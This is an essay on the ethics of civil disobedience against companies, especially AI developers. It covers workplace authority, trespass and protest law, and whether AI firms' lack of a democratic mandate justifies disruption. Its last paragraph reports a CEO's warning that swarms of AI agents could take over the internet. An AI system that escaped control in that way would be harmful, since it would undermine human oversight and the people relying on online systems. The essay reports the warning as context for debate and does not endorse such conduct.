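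The strength of this reply depends on the worker. It is convincing about Flint in 1936, when jobs were scarce and the company had replaced and blacklisted union men. It is much less convincing about a machine-learning engineer with several offers from rival firms. That engineer may still have no say in what the company builds, but "dictatorship" is a poor word for an employer that has to compete for its workers. However, if only a handful of companies do the work the engineer trained for, and all of them are run in the same way, even a well-paid engineer has little influence over how the work is done.

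The objection can also work against the people who make it. If staying in a job amounts to consent, the company does have authority over its staff, because consent is a usual source of authority. An employee who defies the company is then disobeying in the ordinary sense, and the only question is whether the disobedience is justified.

A more radical critic would deny that companies have any authority to disobey. Beckman (2026), in *Legitimate Authority and the Business Corporation*, disputes the premise that companies necessarily govern by appeal to authority, and complains that writers who make this claim hardly ever define the conditions for exercising authority. Legal philosophers such as Raz use the word strictly: someone who claims authority over you claims that their order is itself a reason for you to act, whatever you think of its merits. Someone who offers to pay you for doing something,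 and will stop paying if you don't, makes no such claim. If managers only make offers of this kind, an employee who refuses has turned down an offer or broken a contract, but has not disobeyed an authority.

Some workplaces probably are like that, particularly those that mostly hire contractors for separate tasks. But many managers expect people to do as they are told because of who is telling them, and they treat refusal as insubordination, a word that would make no sense between a buyer and a seller. Walzer's argument requires only that the protester's own company has authority. Because of Beckman's objection, anyone defending a workplace occupation has to show that it does.

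### When public power passes into private hands

Walzer and Anderson write about the power that companies have always had over their staff, whereas Scheuerman's 2016 article is about a change in the state. He argues that governments have handed some of their authority to private bodies and some to supranational ones, and that both shifts undermine Rawls's theory of civil disobedience. According to Scheuerman, Rawls adopted the optimistic postwar belief that a liberal democratic nation state could regulate and perhaps civilise capitalism.

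Rawls's protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice and count on the majority to put the matter right. Suppose that a private contractor runs a prison and treats the inmates badly, under a long contract that the government cannot easily end. Protesters may persuade most citizens and still not change anything for some time. The contractor's managers have the power to improve conditions, but they have no reason to care about the voters' sense of justice unless ignoring it harms their interests. Protesters may therefore need to put pressure on the contractor as well as appeal to the majority.

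Walzer's argument leaves out people governed by a company they never agreed to work for, such as prisoners held by a private contractor. A private firm may also govern the people its guards police or whose benefits it administers. In such cases the company exercises power that used to belong to a public body, and the people subject to that power can claim the protections they would have had against that body.

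Scheuerman thinks some features of Rawls's account are still useful even if the assumptions behind it no longer hold. His argument is about state authority, which limits the companies it can cover. A company that makes cars or trains an AI model has not taken over a job that the state used to do. To include such a company, one would have to show, case by case, that the state has lost the ability to regulate it, and a government that chooses not to regulate an industry still has that ability.

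In *Corporate civil disobedience* (2025), Scheuerman uses the view of the company as a private government to argue against the idea that companies themselves might commit civil disobedience, which the legal scholar Susanna Kim Ripken has defended. One possible example is the American companies that promised to help employees travel for abortions while some state legislatures were declaring such help illegal. Scheuerman replies that in a large company a few managers or owners would decide to break the law without consulting staff or most shareholders. He cites Hobby Lobby, a chain of shops whose evangelical owners won an exemption from rules on contraceptive insurance in 2014, although its 46,000 employees had no say. He doubts that an organisation run like this can have a conscience in the sense the theory of civil disobedience requires, or be called nonviolent when it holds so much coercive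 power over its members.

Scheuerman makes an exception for some small businesses, such as the family-owned hotels in Atlanta that defied segregation and lost money for it, and he is more lenient when democracy is under attack. His argument is consistent with Walzer's, because a company that rules its staff without their consent gives them a reason to disobey it and also lacks the standing to disobey the law in their name. Scheuerman admits that protest groups can have unaccountable leaders too, but he thinks members of a movement or a party have at least some means of checking their leaders, while most employees have none.

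### The stranger at the door

These arguments help justify disobedience by insiders, the people who are subject to a company's rules. Technology workers who sit down in an executive's office to protest against a contract fit Walzer's argument reasonably well, even if they are better paid than the men at Flint. But most people who have blocked the doors of AI companies did not work there. They may believe that the company is putting them in danger, but it has never given them orders.

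Walzer's argument breaks down almost immediately when applied to an outsider at OpenAI's door. The company does not govern the outsider, apart from telling visitors where they may stand. The outsider never took a job there, so the question of what they agreed to by taking one does not arise. They can still appeal to the state for protection as a citizen. But when the police come, they enforce the general law of trespass, which the outsider probably accepts, rather than helping the company impose its rules on someone who has to live under them. The case therefore lacks the step that turned a workplace dispute into civil disobedience against the company.

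Outsiders can claim that a company's decisions affect them although they had no part in making them, as when a firm releases a dangerous product or takes a risk that could harm the public. In one respect their case is stronger than that of employees, who can be told that they are free to leave. An engineer who thinks the work is reckless can resign, although the danger will remain, but a neighbour of the building doesn't have that option. Scheuerman observes that communities near a company often have fewer ways out than its workers, and that the company is usually the one that can threaten to leave.

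Being affected by someone is different from being governed by them. A reckless driver who speeds past a pedestrian puts the pedestrian at risk but has no authority over them. The pedestrian has every right to complain, and perhaps to stop the car if that is the only way to prevent a death, but nobody would call this disobeying the driver. The complaint is about harm, and its strength does not depend on whether the driver was elected or whether pedestrians have a vote on how fast people drive, though those things may matter for who should set the speed limit.

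Workers and outsiders also seek different remedies. Workers who are governed without a say can ask for one, and the union at Flint was a form of it. The Flint workers also had a special claim to decide how the plant should run, because they worked there. An outsider who wants an AI company to stop training a model is asking it to give up work that its own staff may want to continue, which makes Walzer's requirement of democratic aims harder to meet. An outsider can meet it fairly easily by demanding a binding public regulator or a vote, but one who intends to block the doors until the company gives in is trying to decide the matter for everybody, including the staff.

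Companies often affect people, for example by raising prices, closing shops or beating a competitor, and this does not normally justify breaking the law. An outsider therefore has to explain why a particular effect is different, usually by showing that the harm is grave, hard to undo, and imposed on people who have not accepted the risk. Walzer's workers could point to the rules GM already imposed on them, without having to prove that GM would hurt anyone in the future. An outsider who fears what an AI system may do has to defend a forecast that reasonable people will dispute.

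One can argue that outsiders are governed after all by pointing to the state's role in creating companies. In a working paper for the Berlin research group SCRIPTS, the philosopher Tully Rector argues that the authority of the liberal state creates and empowers corporations, and that competition then drives them to use their powers in ways that violate liberal norms. He concludes that citizens have reasons to contest the political order that permits this. The argument gives outsiders standing, since laws made in their name give the company its legal existence and protect its property. But they have that standing as citizens, so their complaint is against the state that allows the company to act as it does. The argument also applies to every corporation, including harmless ones, so it cannot by itself show that any particular company is an appropriate place to protest.

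A company has limited authority over the users of its AI products. It sets rules for them, decides what its systems will do for them, and can close their accounts, but most people can easily leave. Its authority would be more serious if people needed its system to do their jobs or deal with public offices, because they could not avoid its rules.

The same protest can include people who work for the kind of company they oppose and people who have only suffered from what such companies do. *Globalization, Disobedience, and the Rule of Law* (2016) describes the 1999 Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization, where trade unionists angry about job losses marched with environmentalists, indigenous people defending their land and anarchists opposed to all corporate power. Horowitz gives a reason not to dismiss the second group's case. The young men he advised on refusing military service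 all appealed to their own consciences rather than to membership of a group, and he thought that was enough.

An outsider can appeal to conscience, because acting on conscience does not require membership of any group. But the draft refusers had received an order, which they disobeyed on grounds of conscience. An outsider acting against a company has no order to refuse, so the appeal to conscience has to justify interfering with what other people are doing. That takes a stronger reason than refusing to take part, and the reason has to come from the danger the company creates and the failure of public authorities to deal with it.

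## How much protection does a company's property deserve?

Outsiders who interfere with a company's work usually do it on premises they don't own, and how strong a justification they need depends partly on how much the premises matter. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a trespass wrongs the owner, how serious that wrong is, and whether the state should use its police and courts to protect the owner.

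### A wrong can be small

Suppose a stranger eats lunch in your garden while you are away and takes the wrappers home. You have lost nothing, but it was up to you who used the garden, and most people would say you deserve an apology. Protesters who stay in a lobby after the receptionist has asked them to leave wrong the company in the same way. So doing no harm is not a complete defence of a trespass. But owners have vital reasons to keep people out of some places and petty reasons for others, and a trespass is only as serious as the reasons it goes against.

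Whether the state should help enforce a company's property rights is a separate question. In England an owner can sue a trespasser for damages or an injunction, but simply being on the land is not usually a crime. The High Court explained in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Elliott Cuciurean* (2022) that a trespasser commits aggravated trespass only by also doing something there intending to obstruct or disrupt a lawful activity, or to intimidate people out of it. Parliament has therefore left many real wrongs to the civil courts. A state may have reason to refuse an owner any help, as the students' lawyers asked it to do in the lunch-counter cases. It may also have reason to help an owner whose complaint is slight, because an owner who cannot call the police will rely on private guards, and at Flint the company's guards kept food from the strikers.

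### What the right to exclude is for

The right to exclude is strongest in a home. People need a safe place that they can close to others, where they can sleep, wash and quarrel unobserved. They also want to live there as they like without explaining themselves, and some earn their living there. A sit-in in a chief executive's kitchen would be a serious wrong even if the protesters were considerate.

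A company's lobby lacks most of what makes a home deserve protection, since nobody lives in it and the company built it to receive strangers. The company still has an interest in control, meaning the power to decide who uses the place and for what. This interest matters because a company without that control would have to put up with every group that had a grievance. Allowing climate activists to occupy an oil company's lobby raises the question of whether anti-abortion activists may occupy a private clinic's. A good answer is that they may not, because the clinic's patients have privacy to lose. But that answer implies that what matters most about the property is what happens to the people inside.

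A forecourt, the paved area between the street and the building, deserves less protection. People cross it on their way to somewhere else, and often nothing marks where it begins. Protesters who stand on it with placards hardly affect anyone's privacy or safety. If they block the only vehicle entrance, they affect the company's livelihood, but blocking the public road would affect it just as much.

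A locked front door is different because the company has invited nobody in. If protesters break through it, they reach desks, files and people who thought they were alone, so privacy and security matter almost as much as they would in a home. If they chain the door from the outside without entering, they wrong people mainly by stopping their work and by trapping anyone inside, which would be dangerous in a fire.

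A company has no private life, but its staff do, so a trespasser in its offices can wrong particular people. Staff keep medical letters in their drawers, and their home addresses are on the company's computers. A receptionist facing thirty strangers cannot know that all of them are peaceful. Companies also hold property for real people, including shareholders saving for a pension, and employees depend on that property for their wages.

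Both replies are sound, but they justify less protection than a company might want. The receptionist's fear would be just as real in a government office, so it is a reason not to frighten receptionists, whoever owns the building. The shareholders' interest does depend on ownership, but it is financial. Damages can make up for a financial loss if the protesters can pay them, whereas nothing fully makes up for an invasion of someone's bedroom. A two-hour sit-in at a large company also costs each shareholder almost nothing. The same sit-in at a family bakery might cost the owners a day's income, so the bakery's property deserves more protection.

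### A company town and a shopping centre

American judges have used similar distinctions to decide when people may speak on private land against the owner's wishes. In the US Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the land was Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile. The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned the whole town, including its streets, sewers and shops, and paid a deputy sheriff to police it. A Jehovah's Witness stood on the pavement near the post office to hand out religious literature. When she refused to leave, the deputy arrested her, and an Alabama court convicted her of remaining on private premises after a warning.

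Alabama argued that the company could control people in Chickasaw as a homeowner controls guests. Justice Black, writing for the majority, rejected the comparison. He reasoned that the more an owner opens property to the public for its own advantage, the more the rights of those who use it limit the owner's. Chickasaw worked like any other town, and its residents needed uncensored information to act as citizens. So the state could not punish someone for handing out leaflets there just because a company owned the town. Many Americans lived in such places, and Black cited figures from the early 1920s in which about half of the country's soft-coal miners lived in company houses. Justice Reed, who had defended the Fansteel strikers' jobs, dissented on the owner's side. He objected that the ruling let people stay on private land against the owner's will if the only objection to their presence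 was that they were spreading their religion.

In *Logan Valley* (1968), the Court extended this reasoning to union members picketing a supermarket in a Pennsylvania shopping centre. The nearest public ground was at least 350 feet from the shop, too far for customers to read a placard. Black dissented, saying a shopping centre was nothing like Chickasaw.

Four years later, the US Supreme Court retreated in *Lloyd Corp. v. Tanner* (1972), which concerned five young people who handed out invitations to a meeting against the draft and the Vietnam War inside a fifty-acre shopping centre in Portland, Oregon. They were quiet and dropped no litter, and one customer complained. Guards told them to stop or face arrest, and suggested they use the public pavements outside, where they carried on. By five votes to four, the Court sided with the owner. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that the owner had invited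 the public to shop, not to use the centre for any purpose they liked. Unlike Gulf Shipbuilding, the owner had not taken over the work of a government. The leaflets also had nothing to do with the centre, and everyone entering or leaving had to cross public streets, so the protesters could reach the same people from outside.

By this reasoning, the strikers in the US Supreme Court's *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976) had a better claim. They worked in a Butler Shoe Company warehouse and picketed one of the company's shops inside a mall near Atlanta, until the mall's manager threatened them with arrest for trespass. Their dispute was with a business in the mall, and its customers were inside. But Justice Potter Stewart applied the state-action doctrine and held that the constitutional guarantee of free speech did not cover them, because the mall was privately owned. He added that if a mall counted as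 a town, judges could not favour one subject over another there, so strikers could not have a right that anti-war leafleters lacked. After this decision, *Logan Valley* was no longer good law.

The strikers could still rely on labour law, and the Court sent the case back to the Labor Board to weigh their rights under the statute against the owner's. Stewart noted that it might matter that the land belonged to Scott Hudgens, the mall's owner, and not to the shoe company. This is a fair moral point too, since a protester who occupies a rented office may harm a landlord who has no part in the dispute. But the constitutional ruling settles only whom the Constitution binds, not whether Hudgens had a good reason to send the strikers away.

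### California's benches

Some states have given protesters more rights on company property than the federal constitution does. In Campbell, California, a group of high-school students collected signatures against a United Nations resolution on Zionism in the courtyard of the PruneYard shopping centre. A guard told them to leave and suggested they use the pavement instead. They sued, and in *Robins v. Pruneyard Shopping Center* (1979) the Supreme Court of California ruled for them by four votes to three, holding that the state's constitution protects reasonable speech and petitioning in shopping centres.

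The owner then argued that California had taken his property without compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in 1980. It accepted that the right to exclude others is an essential part of owning property, but saw no sign that a petition table would unreasonably reduce the value or use of a shopping centre. The owner could regulate when, where and how people petitioned, and could put up a sign disowning their message. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who had been the students' lawyer in the sit-in cases, agreed but thought that owners kept a core right against trespass that no state could lightly abolish. He wrote that California had not infringed that right because it had not let anyone invade a "personal sanctuary".

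The Supreme Court of California later narrowed the rule in *Ralphs Grocery v. UFCW Local 8* (2012). Union members had picketed a Sacramento supermarket eight hours a day, five days a week, on a private walkway about fifteen feet wide outside its only customer entrance. The court held that the state constitution did not protect speech there. It limited the right to areas that an owner has designed and furnished so that shoppers will gather to relax or talk. People use the space around a doorway to get in and out, and petitioners there are more likely to interfere with business.

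The point about doorways is persuasive because a table does more harm at an entrance than in a courtyard. The point about furniture is weaker, since an owner who dislikes petitioners could apparently get rid of them by removing the benches.

The union kept some protection anyway. Two California statutes restrict injunctions against peaceful picketing in a labour dispute, and judges have applied them to private walkways outside the shop being picketed. The first does not protect pickets who unlawfully block the entrance. The shop still owns the walkway, but legislators have decided that the state will mostly not help it remove peaceful labour pickets. They could extend this rule to other kinds of protest. If they don't, they would have to explain why an employer's critics should face an injunction in cases where its workers would not.

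### An English town centre and a tunnel

The town centre of Washington, in north-east England, is a shopping mall called the Galleries. A public body built it, and a private company, Postel, bought it in 1987. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Appleby and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), Eileen Appleby and her family set up two stands at the entrance in March 1998 to collect signatures against a plan to build on a local playing field. Postel's guards made them stop. The manager later said the owner was strictly neutral on politics and religion. English law generally allowed owners to eject people without any reason.

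The Court found, by six votes to one, that Britain had not violated the campaigners' rights to free expression and assembly. It held that freedom of expression does not include a "freedom of forum", a right to speak wherever one chooses. It left room for an exception where an owner's ban prevents any effective expression, and gave a company town like Chickasaw as a possible example. But Appleby's group could use public footpaths and the old town centre, go door to door or approach the press, and it had gathered about 3,200 letters of support.

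The campaigners replied that the Galleries was the best place to reach people. The Court called it speculation whether more people would have written if the stand had stayed. This was hard to prove, because the guards had not let it stay. In 2001 the council held its own consultation in the Galleries, and about 8,500 people responded. Judge Rait Maruste dissented, arguing that the case was nothing like one about a person's home because public authorities and public money had created the place. In the title of *Strasbourg Succumbs to the Temptation* (2003), David Mead criticised the Court for making "a God of the Right of Property".

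Elliott Cuciurean went much further than Appleby. He dug a tunnel on farmland in Staffordshire that the government was acquiring for HS2, a high-speed railway, and slept in it for several nights in March 2021 to hold up the work. Removing him and two other protesters cost about £195,000, and contractors lost two and a half days. A judge acquitted him of aggravated trespass, partly because the delay was tiny compared with a project that would take twenty years and cost billions.

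The High Court ordered a conviction. It held that prosecutors did not have to prove that convicting him was proportionate, because Parliament had already struck the balance by limiting the offence to trespassers who mean to intimidate, obstruct or disrupt. It also held that deliberate disruption was at the edge of what the rights to expression and assembly protect, and that opponents of the railway had other ways to protest. The judges rejected the comparison with the total budget because protesters could make the same argument at every site along the line. They were right to reject it, since if no single delay counts because the project is large, enough small delays could stop it without anyone having done anything serious.

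The ruling is limited because the land belonged to a government minister and the judges gave weight to Parliament's approval of the railway, approval a company can seldom claim for its products. The judges also suggested, without deciding, that protest rights might not apply at all on land closed to the public. The barristers of One Pump Court found this worrying in *What does DPP v Cuciurean mean for protestors?* Doughty Street Chambers reported in *Tim Moloney QC and Adam Wagner act in important Supreme Court protest* that the Lord Chief Justice had given Cuciurean leave to appeal to the Supreme Court.

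The defence available to protesters can depend on whether they are on a company's land or a public highway. Six Animal Rebellion protesters locked themselves to two bamboo structures and a van at Arla Foods' dairy in Aylesbury and, according to *Does Aggravated Trespass Require Proof of Mens Rea* (2023), blocked the way in for nearly seventeen hours. They did not know that they were on private land. Estates Gazette reports the ruling that this made no difference, because prosecutors need not prove that trespassers knew they were trespassing. If the protesters had blocked a public highway instead, causing the dairy the same loss, they could have argued that they had a lawful excuse, and a court would have had to consider whether a conviction was proportionate.

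### Is the pavement enough?

In many of these cases, someone suggested that the protesters use the public pavement instead. Guards did so in Portland and Campbell, and in 2025 police offered people blockading OpenAI the pavement a few feet away. That wasn't possible in Chickasaw, because the company owned the pavements too. Protesters won there and in *Logan Valley*, where public ground was too far away. They lost in Portland and Washington, where judges thought they could reach their audience from somewhere else.

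This pattern has exceptions. In *Hudgens*, the Court did not need to consider whether the strikers had anywhere else to go, because it found that they had no constitutional right to weigh against the owner's property rights. The students at the PruneYard won even though they could have used the pavement. The U.S. Supreme Court said that a state could consider access to the mall necessary even if other channels existed. So an available pavement counts heavily against protesters when judges balance speech against property, but judges do not always balance the two, and a state may choose a different balance.

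The argument that protesters can speak elsewhere is a good moral argument when they can say the same thing to the same people from the pavement, because they then have no need to override the owner's wishes. Protesters on a city-centre pavement can address the public, but they can't easily reach engineers who drive into an underground garage. The judges in *Logan Valley* worried that suburban businesses could surround themselves with car parks and escape the criticism that a high-street shop has to put up with. A company on a private campus can escape it in the same way. An owner who has arranged the land so that nobody can get near the staff has less right to tell protesters to speak elsewhere.

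Being allowed to protest on the pavement does not help protesters who want to stop the work. The High Court thought that freedom of expression hardly covers them anyway, which seems correct, because obstructing a digger is not mainly a way of saying something. They can still argue that the work is harmful enough to justify interrupting it, but that needs separate evidence, and they cannot support it by complaining that nobody would let them speak.

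### One protest in three places

Suppose thirty people want a software company to publish its safety tests before it releases a product. The company has 400 staff in a building with one entrance. The protesters come for five hours a day on three days. On Monday they stand on the pavement with placards, on Tuesday they sit in the lobby and refuse to leave, and on Wednesday they chain the front door shut.

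Monday's protest costs the company almost nothing. Staff can read the placards, take a leaflet or stop to argue, and nobody has to break the law, but the managers can ignore it.

On Tuesday the protesters wrong the company by staying, and the receptionists have an unpleasant day. If getting past the protesters delays each of the 400 staff by fifteen minutes, the company loses 100 working hours. But staying adds quite a lot to the protesters' message. It shows that they will accept arrest for their cause, which Rawls thought was evidence of sincerity, and the managers have to decide in front of their own staff whether to talk to them or call the police.

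On Wednesday the company loses up to 2,000 working hours, twenty times as many. That is £120,000 at £60 an hour, or £30,000 if three-quarters of the staff can work from home. Dairy workers can't do their jobs from home, so the same chain would do more damage at a dairy. Cleaners on hourly pay may lose the morning's wages, even though the company can absorb its own loss.

The chain adds less to the protesters' message than the sit-in did, and what they gain on Wednesday is mostly pressure. The chain makes them look more determined, and a photograph of it may reach a newspaper. But staff locked out in the rain are harder to persuade than staff walking past a placard, and people may end up discussing the chain instead of the safety tests.

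If the protesters want people to hear about the missing tests, Tuesday's sit-in achieves that nearly as well as Wednesday's chain while disrupting a twentieth as many hours of work. To justify the other 1,900 hours, they would have to show that the product is dangerous enough to be worth interrupting, and that shutting an office for five hours reduces the danger. The second claim is particularly hard to make about a company whose engineers can work from home.

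## Does a company's lack of a democratic mandate make disobedience easier to justify?

Protesters who cannot show that closing an office makes anyone safer may still argue that the company had no right to decide the matter alone. A democratic mandate is authorisation to decide on behalf of the public, given through elections or by bodies answerable to voters. AI companies have no such mandate. In a November 2025 interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, according to Fortune (2025). He said he was deeply uncomfortable that a few companies and a few people were making decisions about AI, and gave this as one reason for supporting regulation.

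### What a vote would have added

The usual case against civil disobedience in a democracy is that it is unfair to other citizens, who had the same say as the protesters and outvoted them. Rawls, Jürgen Habermas and Peter Singer all want protesters to persuade the majority without coercing it. Aitchison (2018), in *Domination and Disobedience*, calls their worry a counter-majoritarian problem, because a loud minority may replace the majority's verdict with its own. Dworkin made this complaint about the protesters against American nuclear missiles in Britain, who he thought were only making it harder for an elected majority to get its way.

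Aitchison points out that a minority defeated in a vote has some ownership of the result if it had a chance to influence it and may win next time. People outside an AI company have neither chance when the company decides to train a more capable model. Nobody outvoted them, so if they obstruct the decision, they are not treating their own votes as worth more than other people's. The counter-majoritarian objection therefore seems not to apply, and disobedience against a company is to that extent easier to justify.

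Nobody elected the local baker, but that is no reason to chain the bakery's doors. In a free society people make most decisions without a mandate, and they should. Most supporters of both democracy and markets think that voters should settle some questions and buyers and sellers should settle others. So protesters need to show that the company is deciding something the public should decide. Their best reason is that the company's decisions pose a grave risk that people have not accepted, which outsiders need to show anyway. Amodei's discomfort is more useful to protesters than his admission that nobody elected him, which is true of almost every chief executive. His discomfort suggests that he too thinks these decisions should not be left to companies.

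The lack of a mandate also deprives protesters of an argument. Citizens can say that their government acts in their name and that they therefore have a special duty to oppose its injustices. The legal philosopher Leslie Green observes in *Globalization, Disobedience, and the Rule of Law* that this is less true, and often untrue, of powerful corporations. An American who opposed the Vietnam War could say "not in my name", but it would be odd to say that to a software company unless the speaker works there or owns its shares.

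### Has a silent legislature decided anything?

Defenders of the company can reply that elected legislatures made trespass law and left companies free to build AI, so the protester still overrides a democratic choice, though indirectly.

They are right about trespass. Legislators and judges bound by the laws they make have settled that owners may close their premises, and someone who stays in the lobby defies that rule. But the same rule protects churches, union halls and abortion clinics, and legislators did not adopt it to encourage AI development. *Disaggregating Political Authority*, a critique of Rawls, proposes that whether citizens may take the law into their own hands depends on which forms of authority their political order has. This gives a reason to judge the law of trespass separately from the freedom to build AI. A state might have full authority over who may enter a building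 but have done little to earn deference on what companies do inside it.

The freedom to build AI is harder to assess, because legislators rarely vote for a freedom of this kind. It exists mostly because they have not forbidden the activity. If a legislature debates a bill to license powerful AI models and votes it down, the opponents of AI have lost a vote, and the counter-majoritarian objection again applies almost in full. If no member ever proposes a bill, the legislature has decided nothing. Most real cases fall between these two, such as when a committee never schedules a bill or the session ends before a vote.

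When the students in *Bell v. Maryland* sat down in the Baltimore restaurant, the law neither required nor forbade it to segregate. If the law's silence counted as a democratic decision, the students would have been defying the choice of Maryland's voters to let restaurants exclude Black customers. Few people would now hold that against them. The example shows that the law's silence cannot count for much on its own. It does not prove that silence never counts, because people's approval of the students may be partly due to segregation violating rights that no majority was entitled to vote away.

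CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that, at the time of the Amodei interview, the US Congress had passed no law requiring companies to test their AI systems for safety. Congress has since had bills on advanced AI before it but has enacted none. President Donald Trump, however, has opposed slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. His position carries some democratic weight, since voters elected him and his view is public.

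Still, an AI company that stopped training models would not break any law or disobey any official. By contrast, Parliament had approved the HS2 railway that Elliott Cuciurean tunnelled under, so contractors who gave up would have frustrated its decision. When the law merely permits something, the public has left the choice to the company. Protesters override the public's decision about who gets to choose if they force the company to stop, but not if they persuade it to. So the defenders' reply is weak against a sit-in meant to persuade the managers and fairly strong against a blockade meant to last until they give in.

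### Breaking the law to get more of it

Green, writing about the movement behind the 1999 Seattle protests and similar protests at later summits, treats missing regulation as a possible reason to disobey. He calls classical civil disobedience remedial because protesters ask an effective government that has broken faith with its citizens to repair the breach. He interprets the Seattle protests as constructive. In his account, international trade let people affect one another's vital interests across borders, national governments were losing the power to regulate it, and no international body was taking their place. The protesters broke local laws to demand an effective authority, a strategy Green describes as "law breaking in defense of the rule of law".

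The idea comes from Kant. John Locke thought it unwise, but not wrong, for people to remain without a common government. Kant thought that people who cannot avoid affecting one another must submit to a common law, and may force others to do the same. But he also held that disobeying an existing government is always wrong, so protesters cannot easily rely on him. Green answers that a legal system can be supreme without having a claim to absolute obedience, and that Kant's prohibition covers only functioning governments.

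If Green is right, protesters of this kind have less to prove. People can have a right to do something that is not the right thing to do, such as saying something foolish. Following Raz, Green holds that citizens of a functioning democracy have no right to civil disobedience, though it is sometimes the right thing to do. They must show that their cause is just and that their methods are effective and proportionate. Where no working authority exists, he thinks protesters can appeal to their right to take part in decisions that now exclude them, and need not show that their preferred policy is correct. Opponents of AI companies could then argue that they should have a say over AI without having to defend a disputed forecast of what it will do.

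An American protesting in San Francisco will find it hard to claim that they are excluded from the decision, because they can vote for members of Congress, which could regulate AI companies even though it has not. The argument is better suited to relations between countries. Trump opposed a slowdown because of rivalry with China, and Green has such rivalries in mind when he writes of states acting on their own judgement with no common authority over them. A protester from Kenya or Brazil can literally say that the decision excludes them, because they have no vote for Congress and their own government can restrict the sale of an American AI system but not its training in California.

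Green's account also limits what such protesters may demand. It supports a demand for a public authority, domestic or international, which a company cannot supply. It does not support a demand that the company adopt the protesters' own policy, because their right is to take part in the decision. The account also undercuts the popular complaint that technology companies have become unelected governments. Green thinks the trouble with such companies is that nobody governs them. He notes that Microsoft's annual sales once exceeded Uruguay's national income, but that Microsoft could not raise taxes or an army.

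### Is private pressure vigilantism?

Protesters who make a company change its conduct without going through the legislature may be bypassing democracy themselves, like vigilantes who enforce a private idea of justice instead of leaving that to public officials. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* raises this worry about shoppers. If consumers are entitled to press companies to treat animals better, perhaps they are also entitled to press pharmacies not to stock the "morning after" pill, or Wal-Mart not to sell books they find offensive.

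The philosopher Waheed Hussain gave the worry its fullest form in a 2012 essay that Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, reconstruct and criticise. He starts from the idea that society creates and maintains the power to buy and sell, and may therefore ask what people use it for. A voter may vote but may not sell the vote, because the rich would then buy the result. Similarly, people who buy coffee because it is good and cheap are using the market as intended. If they buy or boycott in order to change how growers live, they are helping to make rules for everybody, and Hussain thinks they must then behave rather like legislators. He permits such pressure under six conditions:

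- It deprives nobody of basic liberties.
- It serves a reasonable conception of the common good.
- The formal democratic process has not already addressed the issue.
- The people applying the pressure decide how to use it in a representative and deliberative way.
- Their campaign produces standards and arguments that could become law.
- They aim to raise awareness and, if necessary, to get the issue onto the legislature's agenda.

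Fink and Schubert object that Hussain's theory gives too much weight to motives. It implies that shoppers who violate its conditions could redeem themselves by selfishly caring only about price. Most single purchases change nothing, but Hussain himself says that ordinary shopping for price and quality has produced new cities and towns. If the conditions apply because shopping changes society, they should apply to selfish shoppers too.

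These are good objections to applying Hussain's conditions to shopping, but they do little to defend a blockade. A blockade is not a purchase, so the exemption for ordinary buying does not cover it. Thirty people with a chain, unlike a single shopper, can also have a large effect on a company. Hussain's conditions, if they apply to anything, apply better to blockades than to buying fair-trade coffee, the case he had in mind.

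A sit-in at an AI company to demand that it publish its safety tests would meet most of these conditions. Publication serves a recognisable public interest, a legislator could copy the demand into a bill, and the third condition is met if no statute covers the matter. The fourth is harder to meet, because people who turn up at a company's lobby have usually chosen themselves and have often agreed among themselves beforehand. A group that wants the company to close down and has no interest in legislation would also fail the sixth.

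The third condition seems too strict. If Congress passed a weak law on safety testing, Hussain would apparently have campaigners stop pressing companies to do better, yet unions and charities routinely press employers to go beyond the legal minimum. One can share his concern for democracy and still reject this condition, because citizens also govern themselves by arguing in public about how people and companies ought to behave. They may come to see publishing safety tests as ordinary decency, and companies may comply without any legislature having voted. Pressure that is part of such an argument does not bypass democracy. This reply helps protesters who explain themselves and answer their critics, but does little for those who simply make it expensive for a company to carry on.

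Nicole Hassoun goes further in *Consumption and Social Change*, arguing that people may consume as they like within the rules where institutions are just. Where institutions are unjust, she permits people to pursue change undemocratically, within moral limits, so long as the change is genuinely positive. But the campaigner against the pharmacy also believes that the change is positive. A democratic procedure is useful precisely when people disagree about whether a change is positive, and we can apply Hassoun's test only after settling that disagreement some other way.

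### Coercion as an answer to domination

Aitchison has a better answer to the charge of vigilantism because he accepts that some protest is coercive and explains when coercion is compatible with democracy. Besides physical force, he counts deceit and imposing burdens as coercion, provided the interference is significant. In his example, blocking a road for an hour is an inconvenience, but blocking it for a week is coercion.

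Aitchison draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy. In this tradition, you are unfree when somebody can interfere in your choices as they please and you have no control over it, even if they never interfere. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern philosopher in the tradition, calls this domination. Aitchison does not think that domination alone justifies coercive protest. It must also be intense, meaning that it damages the life chances of some present or future group, and entrenched, meaning that power distorts the conditions under which argument could change anything. He then allows people without effective political rights, such as undocumented migrants, to use coercion as a substitute for the vote. He also allows it as a remedy where private interests have corrupted lawmaking for everyone.

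Protesters may target the company directly. Aitchison's example is the occupation of sacred lands to stop oil pipelines in North Dakota. He argues that the oil industry has so much leverage over American politics through campaign finance and lobbying that an appeal to voters' sense of justice would come too late. Environmentalists won the public argument for cutting emissions long ago, and governments still have not made the necessary changes. This is a serious problem for William Smith and Daniel Markovits, who would let protesters use limited coercion to force an issue into debate but not to settle it. Getting an issue onto the agenda achieves little if the same companies still control what happens next.

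The case is less clear for AI. The harm from a serious accident would be intense enough, but protesters would also have to show that AI companies are distorting the lawmaking process, and the companies' leaders have been publicly asking for restrictions. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September 2026, within nine hours of one another, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development. Amodei warned the same day that swarms of AI agents, programs that act on their own, could take over the internet in as little as six months. On 2 December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all, on a single day, pleaded for strict limits.

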